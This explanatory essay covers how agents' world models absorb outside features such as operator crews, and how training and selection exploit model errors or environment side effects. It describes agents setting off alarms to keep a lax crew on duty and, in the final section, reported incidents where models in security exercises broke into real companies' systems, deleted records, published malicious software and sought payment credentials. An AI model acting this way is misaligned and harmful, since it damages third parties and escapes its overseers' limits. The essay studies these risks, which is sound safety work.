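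To plan, an agent needs a model that takes its actions into account. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) distinguishes between models that predict the next internal state from the current one alone and models that also take the agent's action as an input. When engineers train the second kind on logs, it can pick up any statistical relation between past actions and crews, including misleading ones. For example, heat waves might cause both alarms and overtime. The model may then predict that alarms cause overtime, and the agent will set off alarms to no effect, much as an agent might disable a switch that isn't connected. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) therefore requires a useful model to predict what changes when somebody intervenes, as well as which observations vary together.

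### What a capable agent must have learned

Many systems learn a policy directly and have no separate model to inspect. Richens, Abel and colleagues proved in *General agents contain world models* (2025) that if such a system can reach a wide enough range of goals, its choices contain a model anyway.

Their environment is an MDP without a reward function. A goal is a sequence of steps, such as reaching one state and then another, or a choice between several such sequences. The number of steps is the goal's depth, n. The agent has a failure rate δ if it achieves every goal up to that depth with at least 1 − δ times the highest possible probability. Let P be the real probability that a certain action in a certain state leads to a certain next state. Someone who sees only the agent's choices can then estimate P with an error of at most

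√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

The method works like offering the agent a series of bets. Suppose operators override a certain command with probability 0.35. A tester gives the agent a goal that it meets if it starts with action a and the operators override at most k of the next 20 commands, or if it starts with action b and they override more than k. With k = 6, the probability of at most k overrides is 0.42, so a good agent starts with b. With k = 7, the probability is 0.60, so it starts with a. Because the agent switches at k = 7, the tester estimates the override probability as 7/20, or 0.35.

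An agent that is perfect at goals of depth 51 reveals a model that is accurate to within 0.1 for an event with probability 1/2. For an event that happens once in 1,000 tries, the error bound is about 0.006, which is six times the event's probability. An agent can therefore be very good at running a plant and know almost nothing about rare events such as emergency stops.

Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of the method in randomly generated environments with 20 states and 5 actions. The recovered models became more accurate as the agents learned to reach deeper goals, even though the agents violated the theorem's assumptions by failing completely at some goals.

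The theorem has an exception for agents that care only about the next state. Such an agent can be optimal without its choices revealing anything about the transition probabilities. The exception does not apply to BoMAI, because it plans over a whole episode.

The theorem implies that an agent must have learned how its actions affect crews if the crew on duty is part of the state and the agent can reliably achieve goals such as "keep the relaxed crew here until noon". But cooling agents are not given goals like that. The theorem also assumes that the agent sees the full state, and a plant's sensors do not show who is on duty. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, removed this assumption and allowed agents to choose at random, provided their failure rate is below 1/2. The goals still have to be about the real states.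 Cifuentes notes that if they refer only to what the agent observes, an agent can be optimal without knowing the underlying world.

There is still a practical reason to expect leaks when the plant's behavior depends on people. Suppose the agent must cool a server hall by morning. One large chiller succeeds 90% of the time under the relaxed crew but 30% under the cautious crew, who tend to shut it off. Several small chillers succeed 60% of the time under either crew. If each crew is on duty half the time, an agent that ignores crews succeeds 60% of the time whichever method it uses. An agent that can tell who is on duty picks the better method and succeeds 75% of the time. The agent that ignores crews therefore falls short of the achievable success rate by a fifth, which is a failure rate of 0.2 relative to that best result. If the operator accepts that rate, the agent may not track crews,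 but if the operator keeps training for better results, it probably will.

This pressure leads toward a model that represents crews, but not necessarily one in which the agent can influence them. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026) describes an earlier result by Richens and Everitt that bears more directly on influence. They showed that an agent that keeps performing well while somebody changes how its environment works must have learned an approximate causal model of that environment. An agent that has to cope with new rosters and broken sensors may therefore need to know what causes what.

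None of these results shows what an agent does with its model. Richens and colleagues say their proof shows that the policy contains a model, but not that the agent uses it to plan.

### Inferring facts that nobody included

Deleting every mention of an outside feature from the training data may not keep a language model from learning about it, because the model can sometimes infer a missing fact from indirect evidence. In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned (further trained) GPT-3.5 on distances and directions between known cities and five hidden ones, identified only by code names such as "City 50337". No known city was within 2,000 km of a hidden one. After about 5,000 examples per hidden city, the model named the right city 56% of the time. It could also pick out typical local food, though no example mentioned food.

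In another task, the data contained only the results of individual coin flips, and the model had to learn how biased each coin was. It takes at least 122 flips to tell with 90% confidence whether a coin lands heads 70% or 80% of the time. The researchers compared the probabilities that 24 fine-tuned copies of GPT-3.5 assigned to the two biases, and correctly identified the coin for 22 of them.

The models did worse on harder problems. When two unnamed functions generated the data, GPT-3.5 usually failed to identify both, though it beat the baseline. Treutlein and colleagues also built their datasets to contain a discoverable pattern, while ordinary training data contain mostly irrelevant text. The researchers thought models of the time were unlikely to infer dangerous facts this way. But GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks they compared, and today's models are far more capable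 than either.

Later work found that the inferences can be broad. *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (2026) describes a model trained to give 19th-century names for birds, which then behaved as if it were living in the 19th century on other subjects too. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025) describes models that learned to choose risky options and could report that they were risk-takers. According to *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025), models can also learn which sources in their training data are reliable and absorb more from those.

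All these models had already been trained on a large amount of human text. GPT-3.5 could identify Paris from distances because that text included Paris's location. A model trained from scratch on cooling logs has no such source of possible explanations. It might detect that the readings change every eight hours, but it would have no basis for inferring that the cause is people going home.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, challenged this sort of reassurance in his 2008 essay "That Alien Message". In its story, people notice patterns in the flickering of stars, work out that their universe is a simulation, and find a way to act on the beings who run it. Yudkowsky argued that a superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam would be considering general relativity as a hypothesis by the third frame.

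Three video frames of a falling object contain too little information to distinguish general relativity from Newtonian gravity. Near the Earth's surface, general relativity corrects Newton's predictions by roughly one part in a billion. Over a fall of one meter, that is about a nanometer, while one pixel might cover a millimeter. Both theories predict the same video at that resolution, so even a more intelligent observer couldn't use it to tell them apart.

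This is consistent with Yudkowsky's claim, which was only that general relativity would be under consideration, not the favourite. But an agent rarely acts on a hypothesis just because it has thought of it. In the earlier off-switch example, disabling the switch was worthwhile only if the agent assigned a probability above 0.2 to the switch being connected. A far-fetched hypothesis affects what an agent does only when the agent gives up very little by acting on it or the possible gain is very large.

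The same reasoning shows why a shift pattern is easy to learn. Suppose the crews' average water temperatures differ by 0.5°C and individual hourly readings vary with a standard deviation of 2°C. If the readings are independent, the difference is three times its standard error after 288 readings from each crew, which take 36 days to collect with eight-hour shifts. Five years of logs contain far more evidence, so a model could find the pattern with ordinary statistics and would not need to be superintelligent. No model could learn the operators' names from the readings, because the names do not affect the water.

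### Limiting the data

The plant's logs contain only domain data, but they still carry information about the world outside the domain. Restricting a model to its domain is therefore a good safeguard when the data come from a simulator with fixed rules, but a weaker one when they come from a system that people run.

Language models trained only on old text suggest how hard it is to keep outside information out of a model. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026), in *Introducing talkie*, trained a model with 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network) on English text from before 1931. They used a classifier to remove documents containing anachronisms, but the model could still produce the name of the US president in 1936, some of the laws he signed, and some details about the Second World War and the division of Germany.

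Levine and colleagues explain that modern documents may carry the wrong date, and that old books may contain introductions or footnotes by later editors. The modern software they used to transcribe scanned pages sometimes inserted modern facts, and an earlier version of the model produced listicles after being trained with a modern AI judge.

Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, found library stamps, catalog numbers and web addresses in their collection of old books. They removed these and built a new vocabulary from the historical text alone. When they trained the model to follow instructions, they accepted only answers made of words from the historical source passage, plus a few function words such as "the". They still consider it difficult to remove every leak. They mention another group's model, trained on London texts from 1800 to 1875, that produced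 the phrase "Digitized by Google".

Many of these leaks came from how people stored and copied the data, and had nothing to do with the books' subjects. A cooling plant's logs could leak information in the same way. If technicians calibrate the sensors every Monday, the readings will contain traces of the maintenance schedule even if the technicians never touch a chiller.

Filtering works better for making a model bad at a subject than for making it completely ignorant of it. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained language models with 6.9 billion parameters after removing text related to biological threats from the training data. Their stricter filter dropped any document with two or more terms from a blocklist, which removed 8.42% of documents from the main stage of training. The models kept their general abilities and resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning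 on the missing subject, but they could still use the missing facts when the prompt included them. Filtering the training data doesn't limit what a model sees in use, so a cooling agent that can read the operators' messages may learn about the roster from them.

Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, filtered individual tokens (words or parts of words) instead of whole documents, using medicine as a harmless test subject. For their largest models, with 1.8 billion parameters, filtering tokens hindered learning about medicine as much as cutting computing power by a factor of 7,000. Filtering documents was equivalent to a cut by a factor of about 30. Rathi and Radford warn that some data can improve a model's ability in a subject without containing knowledge of it, so a filter that looks for medical content will miss such data.

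*The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) suggests how much a model can learn from such related data. The team trained models to learn patterns in protein sequences, much as chatbots learn patterns in text. They trained some on all the data and others on everything except viral proteins, then tested how well the models predicted the effects of mutations. Going from 8 million to 3 billion parameters raised the unfiltered models' score on viral proteins by 0.196, on a scale where 1 is a perfect correlation with laboratory measurements. The filtered models improved by 0.071, or 36% as much. That percentage is uncertain, with a confidence interval from 13% to 60%, but some of what the filtered models learned from other organisms evidently carried over to viruses.

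Maiwald and colleagues could also undo the filtering. Fine-tuning on the missing proteins restored the lost performance and cost at most about 80 dollars in computing time. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, made relearning harder by training a language model to predict medical text badly while it learned everything else. At 1 billion parameters, restoring the model's performance took more than 20 times as much medical text as it did after filtering alone. This would help against an outsider who retrains a model on purpose. It might also slow down an agent that keeps learning from live data, though neither group tested that.

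### Limiting the model

Limiting a model's size does not necessarily keep outside features out, because training keeps whatever reduces prediction errors most. If the crew on duty explains more of the variation in water temperature than the humidity does, a small neural network may keep the crew and drop the humidity. BoMAI's memory penalty relied instead on the assumption that modeling the outside world takes extra memory.

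Limiting a protein model's size without also filtering its data weakens it on non-viral proteins too, where scores rose by about 0.23 over the same range of sizes. An engineer who chose the smallest unfiltered model to limit its knowledge of viruses would therefore lose slightly more performance on non-viral proteins than on viral ones.

Yudkowsky has suggested a more direct approach, which he calls an epistemic exclusion. The AI would not model a particular part of reality, or would model it only in a deliberately crude way. This is difficult because facts are connected. Suppose an AI is meant to predict the whole world well except for the contents of one basement. The electricity bill, the owner's shopping and the noise through the floor all depend on what is in the basement. An AI trained to predict those things accurately may end up with something that functions as a model of the basement,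 even if it isn't officially one.

The cooling model could get around an exclusion in the same way. If engineers delete the variable for the crew, the model can instead use the power drawn by the control room's lights or coffee machine. If they delete those readings too, it can still use the time of day. Each deletion also removes information that may be useful for cooling.

*For Limited Superintelligences, Epistemic Exclusion is Harder than Robustness to Logical Exploitation* argues that a very capable system might remove its own exclusion. In its scenario, an AI notices that it has trouble thinking about a certain subject, suspects that an enemy planted the block, and removes it to find out. The post acknowledges that this is a single example and that there are valid objections to generalizing from it. The AI in the scenario can examine and rewrite its own thinking, which a cooling controller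 cannot do, so the scenario is a better argument against relying on exclusions in a superintelligence than in an ordinary controller.

A partial exclusion can still be useful. The cooling agent's model can include who is on duty without giving the agent a reason to interfere, as long as it doesn't predict that the agent can change the roster. Engineers could therefore predict the crew with a separate model whose only input is the calendar, so that the predictions don't depend on the agent's actions. The agent could adapt to each crew but could not plan to keep a particular crew on duty. This safeguard fails if the rest of the model also learns to track the crew, for example through the lights, and links the crew to alarms. It also makes the predictions less accurate if alarms really do delay the change of shift.

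### Avoiding models of people

Operators are one example of a more general concern. In *Thoughts on Human Models*, Kumar and Garrabrant argue for developing some AI systems that do not model people. They imagine an advanced AI designing a city's transit system and people reviewing the design. If the AI knows nothing about people, a design that looks good to the reviewers probably is good. If it has learned what reviewers like, it may have found a bad design that looks good to them, so their approval is weaker evidence that the design is good.

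They also expect mistakes in building the system to be less dangerous. An AI that understands human psychology can more easily manipulate people or hide its activities from them. If a programmer accidentally reverses the sign of an AI's goal, the result is likely to be worse when the goal is about human preferences than when it is about solving puzzles.

Kumar and Garrabrant acknowledge several drawbacks. It is hard to say exactly what we want from a system that knows nothing about what people want, and some tasks may require knowledge of people. For example, a transit system is for passengers, so even describing the problem reveals something about them. Abstract puzzles also carry some information about whoever designed them. Close human oversight may also become harder, because a system that learns from its overseers' corrections will probably learn about the overseers.

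At the cooling plant, an agent that doesn't model people cannot foresee that restarting a chiller might injure the technician who is repairing it. Physical barriers and locks that the agent cannot override would protect the technician without requiring the agent to know about people, but engineers have to think of each danger in advance.

Kumar and Garrabrant suggest that an AI trained in a virtual world is much less likely to develop models of people than one trained on human text and video. This is a reason to prefer a simulator where a good one exists. But engineers often use real data because they can't write an accurate simulator.

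### Testing for leaks

Richens and colleagues' series of bets is one way to test an agent without looking inside it. Cifuentes made the method more practical by showing that goals with only two alternatives are enough for agents that do not choose at random. But the tester can learn only about states included in the goals. If a cooling agent accepts only target temperatures, the tester cannot ask about crews. An agent that knows a lot but plans badly may also seem to know less than it does.

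A tester can question a language model directly, but this isn't reliable either. According to The Decoder's *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930 thinks*, Levine and colleagues' model gives answers that cast doubt on a second world war happening, even though it contains some details about that war. A leaked fact may show up in one answer without affecting another.

Testers can measure a model's surprise without having to find the right question to ask. They give the model descriptions of events and calculate how improbable the text is under the model. Levine and colleagues did this with nearly 5,000 events and found that surprise was higher for events after 1930, especially those of the 1950s and 1960s. This shows that the cutoff had an effect, but some later information still leaked into the model. The average surprise for a decade can rise even if the model has learned a few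 of that decade's events well.

Luo and colleagues combined a similar measure with direct questions, using 2,344 events from 1700 to 2025. They asked only about events that a modern model could identify and date correctly. This sensibly removes bad questions but limits the test to well-known history, so it would not detect a model that had learned a library donor's name from a stamp.

A probe is usually a simple formula used to predict an outside feature from the model's internal activity. If a probe correctly predicts which crew is on duty, the model contains information about the crew. This does not show that the agent uses the information, let alone that its model connects the crew to alarms or reward. A failed probe does not show that the information is absent, because the model may store it in a form that a simple formula cannot extract.

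It is easy to read too much into a successful probe. Probes could tell medical from non-medical words almost as well in Rathi and Radford's filtered models as in an unfiltered one, although the filtered models answered medical questions very badly. Rathi and Radford think the probes were mostly separating familiar words from unfamiliar ones. Probes on the filtered models did worse at separating neurology from infectious disease. Richens and colleagues also point out that most probes have to be trained with labeled examples, so it can be unclear whether the knowledge was in the model or in the probe.

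To find a control incentive, a tester has to change something and see how the agent's plans respond. Breaking the connection between the agent's actions and the crew is a better test than swapping the two crews, because an agent that merely adapts to crews will also change its plans after a swap. The tester could, for instance, send everyone home on time whether or not there is an alarm. If the agent then stops setting off alarms before shift changes, it was probably doing so to keep the relaxed crew at work.

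This test works only if the agent's model reflects the new rule, so the tester has to let the agent learn about the change or edit its model directly. If the model still contains the old pattern, the agent will keep setting off alarms, and the tester may wrongly conclude that the alarms serve some other purpose.

The test can also miss a control incentive if the agent would lose more than it gains by acting on it. If setting off an alarm wastes 9 units of energy instead of 5, the agent expects 11 units with an alarm and 12 without, so it never sets one off, and the new rule makes no visible difference. The tester can reveal the incentive in a simulation by reducing the energy an alarm wastes, but only if the simulation includes the crews.

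## What training can exploit without a model of it

Suppose the engineers at the cooling plant succeed in keeping the crews out of their agent's world model. To decide which version of the agent to use, they make twenty with slightly different settings, run each in the real plant for a month, and keep the one that saves the most energy. One version happens to run a chiller badly just before the shift change. As in the earlier example, this sets off an alarm that keeps the relaxed crew at work longer, so the plant saves more energy. The engineers may well keep this version without knowing why it did so well.

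The longer shift is a side effect, since nothing in the agent's planning favored it. But unlike the track that the can-collecting robot wore in the carpet, the longer shift raises the score, so a process that selects on the score will tend to preserve it. Selected behavior is less flexible than a plan. If the plant manager starts sending everyone home on time, an agent that plans around crews can adapt, but the selected version will keep setting off alarms until the engineers compare versions again.

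### Two tests with an unintended way to improve

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, studied which training procedures have this effect. Auto-induced distributional shift is a change in an algorithm's data that the algorithm itself causes. For example, a news recommender scored on how well it predicts clicks can raise its score by learning to predict better or by driving away readers whose clicks are hard to predict. Krueger and colleagues call an incentive hidden if a learner does not learn to follow it even with ample training, and revealed if the learner does.

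They built two very simple "unit tests". In each, the learner can improve in an intended way or in an unintended way, by changing its future data. In the first test, the learner repeatedly guesses two random numbers that average zero, and its loss depends on its squared errors. The intended solution is to guess 0 for both. But if the learner's guess for the second number is above 0.5, the first number will be exactly 0 at the next step.

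Suppose both numbers normally have a variance of 1. Always guessing 0 gives an average loss of 2 per step. Guessing 0 for the first number and just over 0.5 for the second reduces this to about 1.25, because the second guess adds about 0.25 to the loss but makes the first number perfectly predictable. Ordinary gradient descent doesn't find this strategy because it adjusts each guess to reduce the current error, which always pulls the second guess back toward 0.

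In the second test, an agent plays a version of the prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move.

| Previous move | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −1/2 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 1/2 | 0 |

Defecting always earns an extra 1/2 immediately but reduces the next step's reward by 1. The designers set the discount rate to 0, so the agent should care only about its current reward and always defect. An agent that cooperates fails the test because it gives up reward now to improve the situation it will face later, which a discount rate of 0 is meant to prevent. An ordinary learning algorithm with this setting passes.

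### What revealed the incentive

Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, a method for tuning settings such as the learning rate. It trains many learners in parallel and regularly replaces the worst-scoring fifth with copies of the best-scoring fifth. With large populations, learners now often failed both tests. The loss and rewards were unchanged, and each learner still adjusted only to its current results. But learners that happened to guess above 0.5, or to cooperate, had an easier next step, and selection copied them. Failures were more common in larger populations, which contain more unusual learners, and when selection was more frequent.

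Population-based training may lead to cooperation because it evaluates learners over a longer period than the one they optimize over. Krueger and colleagues tested this by replacing it with an outer process that maximized total reward over a set number of steps. This also led to cooperation, but only when the number of steps was greater than one.

Population-based training could produce cooperation even when it selected after every step, so there must be another mechanism. An agent that usually cooperates has usually just cooperated, so it tends to earn 0, while a habitual defector earns −1/2. Suppose one of five cooperators starts to defect. It earns 1/2, and the selection process copies it. Two steps later, both defectors earn −1/2 because they also defected on the previous step, so the process starts replacing them with cooperators.

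This correlation can mislead even a learner with no outer process. Q-learning, a standard algorithm that estimates the value of each action, learned to cooperate most of the time in 10 of 30 runs, even with the discount rate at 0. To get this result, Krueger and colleagues had to give the agent one artificial memory of defecting twice in a row and start it as if it had just cooperated. Without these conditions, it always learned to defect. The result shows that such a failure is possible, but gives little indication of how common it is.

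In the population-based version of the second test, each policy was a single number that set the probability of defecting, so it couldn't contain a model of the game or a plan to influence it. The theorems about trained agents concern which goals fit an agent's past behavior, but here selection produced behavior that looks like an investment in the future without giving the agent any goal about the future.

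### A remedy that worked only in the tests

Krueger and colleagues proposed a remedy called context swapping, which moves each learner to a different copy of the environment at every step. The benefit of a learner's cooperation then goes to whichever learner arrives next, so selection no longer favors the one that cooperated. In both tests, swapping reduced the unwanted behavior to nearly its level without population-based training. The main exception was a population of ten with selection after every step, in which agents still cooperated up to 20% of the time. Swapping also stopped Q-learning from settling on cooperation.

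It did not work in a more complicated simulation of a news recommender, with ten types of user and ten types of article. Showing people an article increased their interest in similar ones, and people who liked what they saw became more likely to return. Population-based training made the recommender more accurate, but users' interests changed faster and further, and the mix of users changed faster. This happened only among recommenders with an accuracy above about 60%. Less accurate ones caused less change with population-based training than without it.

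Because Krueger and colleagues built the simulation so that recommendations would change users, it isn't evidence about how much real recommenders change theirs. It does show that a change in training method can increase the effect. When they combined context swapping with population-based training, it made no clear difference to how much users changed. They think context swapping was unsuitable because the copies of the audience grew different, so the best recommendations for one were no longer the best for another.

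The cooling engineers would have the same difficulty if they rotated twenty controllers through twenty plants, because real plants differ. They could more easily keep the roster fixed during the trial, so that an alarm cannot keep anybody at work. Selection could not then reward longer shifts, though it might reward something else.

Newer research calls this kind of feedback performative prediction. *Partially Performative Prediction* (Lee and Zrnic, 2026) analyzes when methods such as repeated retraining can keep up with data that change partly because of the model and partly for other reasons. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) notes that the feedback can occur within a single training run, for instance if a system keeps learning while people use it, but considers the field's results too preliminary to rely on.

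*Emotional Preferences as Goal-Priority Regulation* (2026) gives an example of an outer process selecting behavior that looks wrong by the designers' subgoals. In its simulation, an outer network controls how much priority trained behaviors give to different objectives. The network sometimes prioritized energy when no batteries were left to collect. The behaviors may have had little training in that situation, and what they did there happened to help the agent survive.

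### The circuit that picked up radio signals

Selection can also exploit physical features that nobody thought of as part of the problem. Bird and Layzell's *The Evolved Radio and its Implications* describes an attempt to evolve an oscillator, a circuit whose output rises and falls at a steady rate, with a target of 25,000 cycles per second. A computer connected ten transistors in different ways through programmable switches, measured how well each physical circuit performed, and bred new designs from the best. Random circuits rarely oscillate, so the score also rewarded a strong output, even if it was only noise.

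Half of the 20 runs produced working oscillators. In some others, high-scoring circuits did not oscillate stably. They seemed to be amplifying radio signals from nearby computers, and those signals were steady enough during the two-millisecond measurement to earn a good score. The metal tracks on the circuit board acted as an aerial.

Other circuits also depended on the laboratory. One set worked only while an oscilloscope was connected, because current flowed through the instrument measuring them. Some oscillators stopped when someone unplugged a soldering iron on a nearby bench. Bird and Layzell argue that a simulation could not realistically have produced the radio, because experimenters simulate only the features they consider relevant.

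The circuit exploited the computers' signals only in the sense that its score depended on them. It had no control over the computers, whereas Krueger and colleagues' recommender changed its users. Selection therefore favours control of an outside feature only if the score depends on that feature and some of the competing designs can affect it.

Another limit is that selection can favor only behavior that some version has already tried. Suppose an outside effect requires five particular actions in a row, with ten options at each step, and only the full sequence helps. An agent that acts at random will find it about once in 100,000 attempts. An agent that plans with a suitable model could find it without any trials. The radio could evolve gradually because even a weak, noisy output earned some points. So selection without planning is more likely to exploit small, frequent effects, such as changes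 in an audience, than to discover an elaborate scheme.

### Fireballs in a learned game

If all the scores come from a model, real radio signals and real crews cannot affect them, but training can exploit errors in the model. Ha and Schmidhuber (2018), in *World Models*, gave an early demonstration with a scenario from the video game Doom, in which the player has to dodge fireballs that monsters throw. The score is the number of time steps the player survives, up to 2,100.

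"World Models" (Ha and Schmidhuber, 2018) describes an agent trained entirely inside a learned simulation of a video game. The simulation consisted of neural networks trained on 10,000 games played at random to predict the next moment of the game, including whether the player would die. In early experiments, the agent discovered a way of moving that kept the simulated monsters from firing during some games. If a fireball began to form anyway, the agent could make it disappear by moving a certain way. The agent had access to the simulation's internal memory, which made such tricks easier to find.

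To make the errors harder to exploit, Ha and Schmidhuber adjusted a setting called temperature, which controls how random the learned game is. They trained an agent at each temperature and tested it in the real game.

| Temperature | Average score in the learned game | Average score in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
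| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |

The two agents with nearly perfect scores in the learned game did slightly worse in the real game than an agent that moved at random, which scored 210. At a temperature of 1.15, the learned game was harder than the real one, and the agent scored higher in the real game. Scores varied a lot from one game to the next, and the best average had a standard deviation of 556.

At the lowest temperature, the monsters failed to fire whatever the agent did, so nearly any policy would have scored well and the agent had nothing to learn. That result therefore doesn't show an agent controlling fireballs. The disappearing fireballs are a clearer case of control, because their disappearance depended on how the agent moved. Making them disappear gains the agent nothing in reality, and neither does disabling the dummy off switch.

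### Why better models do not remove the problem

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) defines a model as exploitable if there are two policies that it ranks in the opposite order from the true environment. If J is a policy's expected total reward in the true environment and Ĵ is the model's prediction of it, exploitation requires policies π and π′ such that

J(π) > J(π′) and Ĵ(π) < Ĵ(π′).

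The paper proves that such a pair exists whenever the agent can freely vary the probabilities of its actions, even within a small range. The exceptions are when the model ranks every policy correctly and when all policies are equally good in either the model or the true environment. The problem remains even among nearly optimal policies.

The theorem assumes finite sets of states and actions. It doesn't say that training will find such a pair, or that choosing the wrong policy will cost much. The paper therefore also calculates how far ahead an agent can look before large reversals become possible. Let δ be the model's largest error in predicting the next state, measured as a difference in probability, and let ε be the largest reversal the designer will tolerate. With rewards between 0 and 1, no larger reversal can occur if the agent's effective horizon, 1/(1 − γ), is at most

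((1 + ε) + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ)) / 2.

If the designer tolerates a reversal worth one step's maximum reward (ε = 1) and the model's error δ is 1%, the safe horizon is 11 steps. Extending it to 101 steps requires an error of at most 0.01%, so a horizon about ten times as long requires a hundredth of the error.

Random errors in the reward are less serious. *On Training in Imagination* (Timor, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues, 2026) shows that errors that average zero do not bias a standard training method, and that running more imagined episodes reduces the noise they add. The errors that training can exploit are consistent ones, such as a fireball that always vanishes when the agent moves a certain way.

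### Agents trained in learned models today

Learned models have improved a lot since 2018. *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025) introduced Dreamer 4, the first agent to obtain diamonds in Minecraft using only recorded data. The task takes more than 20,000 mouse and keyboard actions. Dreamer 4 practiced entirely inside its world model, and part of its training objective kept it close to the behavior it had learned from the recordings. This also helps keep it in situations that the model predicts well.

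Exploitation is still a practical problem, especially for robots. *WoVR* (Jiang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a video model that generates footage of a robot grasping an object successfully when the same actions fail in reality. Training on such videos rewards the robot for failed grasps. The paper's remedies include starting generated episodes close to the difficult moment, so that errors have less time to build up, and updating the model with recordings of the improved policy. The average success rate rose from 51% to 80% on three tasks with one real robot arm, and from 16% to 29% with a second, less precise arm.

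*HaWMPO* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) instead trains a separate network to estimate how unreliable each imagined video is, and reduces the reward accordingly. A real robot's success rate rose from 67.5% to 80%, a difference of only five successes in 40 trials.

Language models can make similar errors when they serve as world models. In an example from *Sample-Efficient Learning from Agent Experience* (2026), an agent in a text game tries to dance. The model replies that the agent can't dance there but adds ten points to the agent's score. The agent takes the points as encouragement and tries singing.

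A model can also look accurate until an agent starts to exploit it. Kieto (2026), in *Learning in Dreams, Winning in Reality*, trained a policy inside a learned model of a battle game in which two teams of five heroes try to destroy each other's towers. The model predicted the right number of falling towers in the games it had learned from, but 1.79 times the real number in the policy's own games.

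At first, the policy repeatedly collapsed, going from about 30 wins in 60 real games to eight or fewer within a few updates. No measurement inside the learned game gave a useful warning. In real games, however, kills and deaths both fell, because the policy was learning to avoid fights. It learned this because the learned game gave too much reward for safe play.

Kieto stopped the collapses by removing the penalty for dying and keeping the policy close to the version that had won the most real games. The system also kept retraining the model on the policy's latest games. The final policy won 70% of its real games from the stronger starting side and none from the weaker side. The game's standard computer player also won none from the weaker side when it played against itself.

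Some of the model's errors still showed in how the policy played. Hero deaths were too rare in the learned game by a factor of 2.4, and the policy took too many risks in the real one, losing 3.3 heroes for every kill. The model also missed most stuns, and the policy seldom used stuns to set up kills.

Kieto's system played about 46,000 real games, mostly to choose between versions of the policy. The real game is a closed program, so there was little outside it for this selection to exploit. But the same procedure in a cooling plant would bring back the late-shift problem. Engineers who test policies in the real environment to catch those that exploit the model may end up favouring policies that exploit the environment.

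Planning each action with a model is often safer than training a policy in it for a long time. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, explains that errors in planning affect the next action, while errors in imagined training become part of the policy. A planner can also observe the real situation after each action and replan. *Dream-MPC* (2026) found only small differences between predicted and actual rewards for an agent that planned a short way ahead and replanned at every step, though it checked this on a single simulated task.

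### Four ways to combine planning and scoring

What an agent or its training can exploit depends on where the agent works out its actions and where its scores come from. An agent without a model can work out its actions by trying them in the true environment.

| Actions worked out in | Scores come from | What can be exploited | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model | World model | Errors in the model and outside features that have leaked into it | The Doom agent |
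| World model | True environment | Any real feature that affects the score, whether or not the model contains it | Cooling agents chosen by trial |
| True environment | True environment | Any real feature that affects the score, if trials happen to reveal it | The radio circuit |
| True environment | World model | Real changes that mislead the model | A controller that cools a sensor |

In the second arrangement, an agent can still act on errors in its model, but training on real scores tends to eliminate versions that score worse as a result. The last arrangement arises when real results are slow or expensive to measure. Suppose engineers test controllers on real chillers but use a learned model to estimate from a few sensors how well each controller cools the hall. A controller that happens to blow cold air straight at a sensor will score well even if the rest of the hall is too warm.

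A chess engine that plans with the exact rules has no errors of this kind to exploit. But suppose its developers run two versions against each other on the same computer, with a time limit, and keep the winner. A version that uses so much memory that it slows its opponent may win more games. Many rounds of this selection could produce an engine that is good at slowing other programs, even though its model contains only the board and the rules of chess.

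## Models that acted on real systems while calling them simulated

A chess engine selected in this way could slow down other programs without representing them. In 2026, language models that know a great deal about computers and companies broke into real ones during security exercises. The models usually described their targets as part of the exercise. Anthropic disclosed four such incidents between July and September.

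### Four exercises with an open connection

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model gets a fictional scenario and has to break into a target machine to retrieve a hidden piece of information, the flag. Anthropic told its models that they were in a simulation and had no internet access, but they did have access because of a misunderstanding with Irregular, the company that built the exercises. The instructions set no limits on where to look for the flag.

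The July post covered three incidents. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), published in September, added a fourth from January. The four incidents involved four models and seven runs, each with roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work. A later search of about 481 million transcripts found no other cases as severe.

| Model | Runs | What it did to real systems |
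|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 4 | Entered the live system of a company with nearly the same name as the fictional target, copied user data and deleted records |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 1 | Published malicious software that 15 outside systems installed, then used one security firm's leaked credentials to enter its database |
| Internal research model | 1 | Broke into an unrelated organization's system and downloaded files |
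| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | 1 | Took control of an outside machine and read one person's private information |

In at least three of the incidents, the models looked elsewhere after the intended task stalled. Opus 4.7 had failed to get the flag from its proper target. The research model's target had shut down automatically after 24 hours. The early Opus 4.6 accidentally made its target unreachable and tried to abandon the task, but the command to do so didn't work. It tried to give up seven more times during the run.

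### Looking for money to finish an exercise

Mythos 5 planned to get the flag by publishing a software package on PyPI, the public repository from which most Python software is installed. It needed an account to publish, and an email address to open the account. The email services it tried required a phone number, which cost money. According to Anthropic, Mythos 5 tried to use credentials for online payment services and looked for cryptocurrency. When this failed, it found a free email service that PyPI had not blocked and used it to register.

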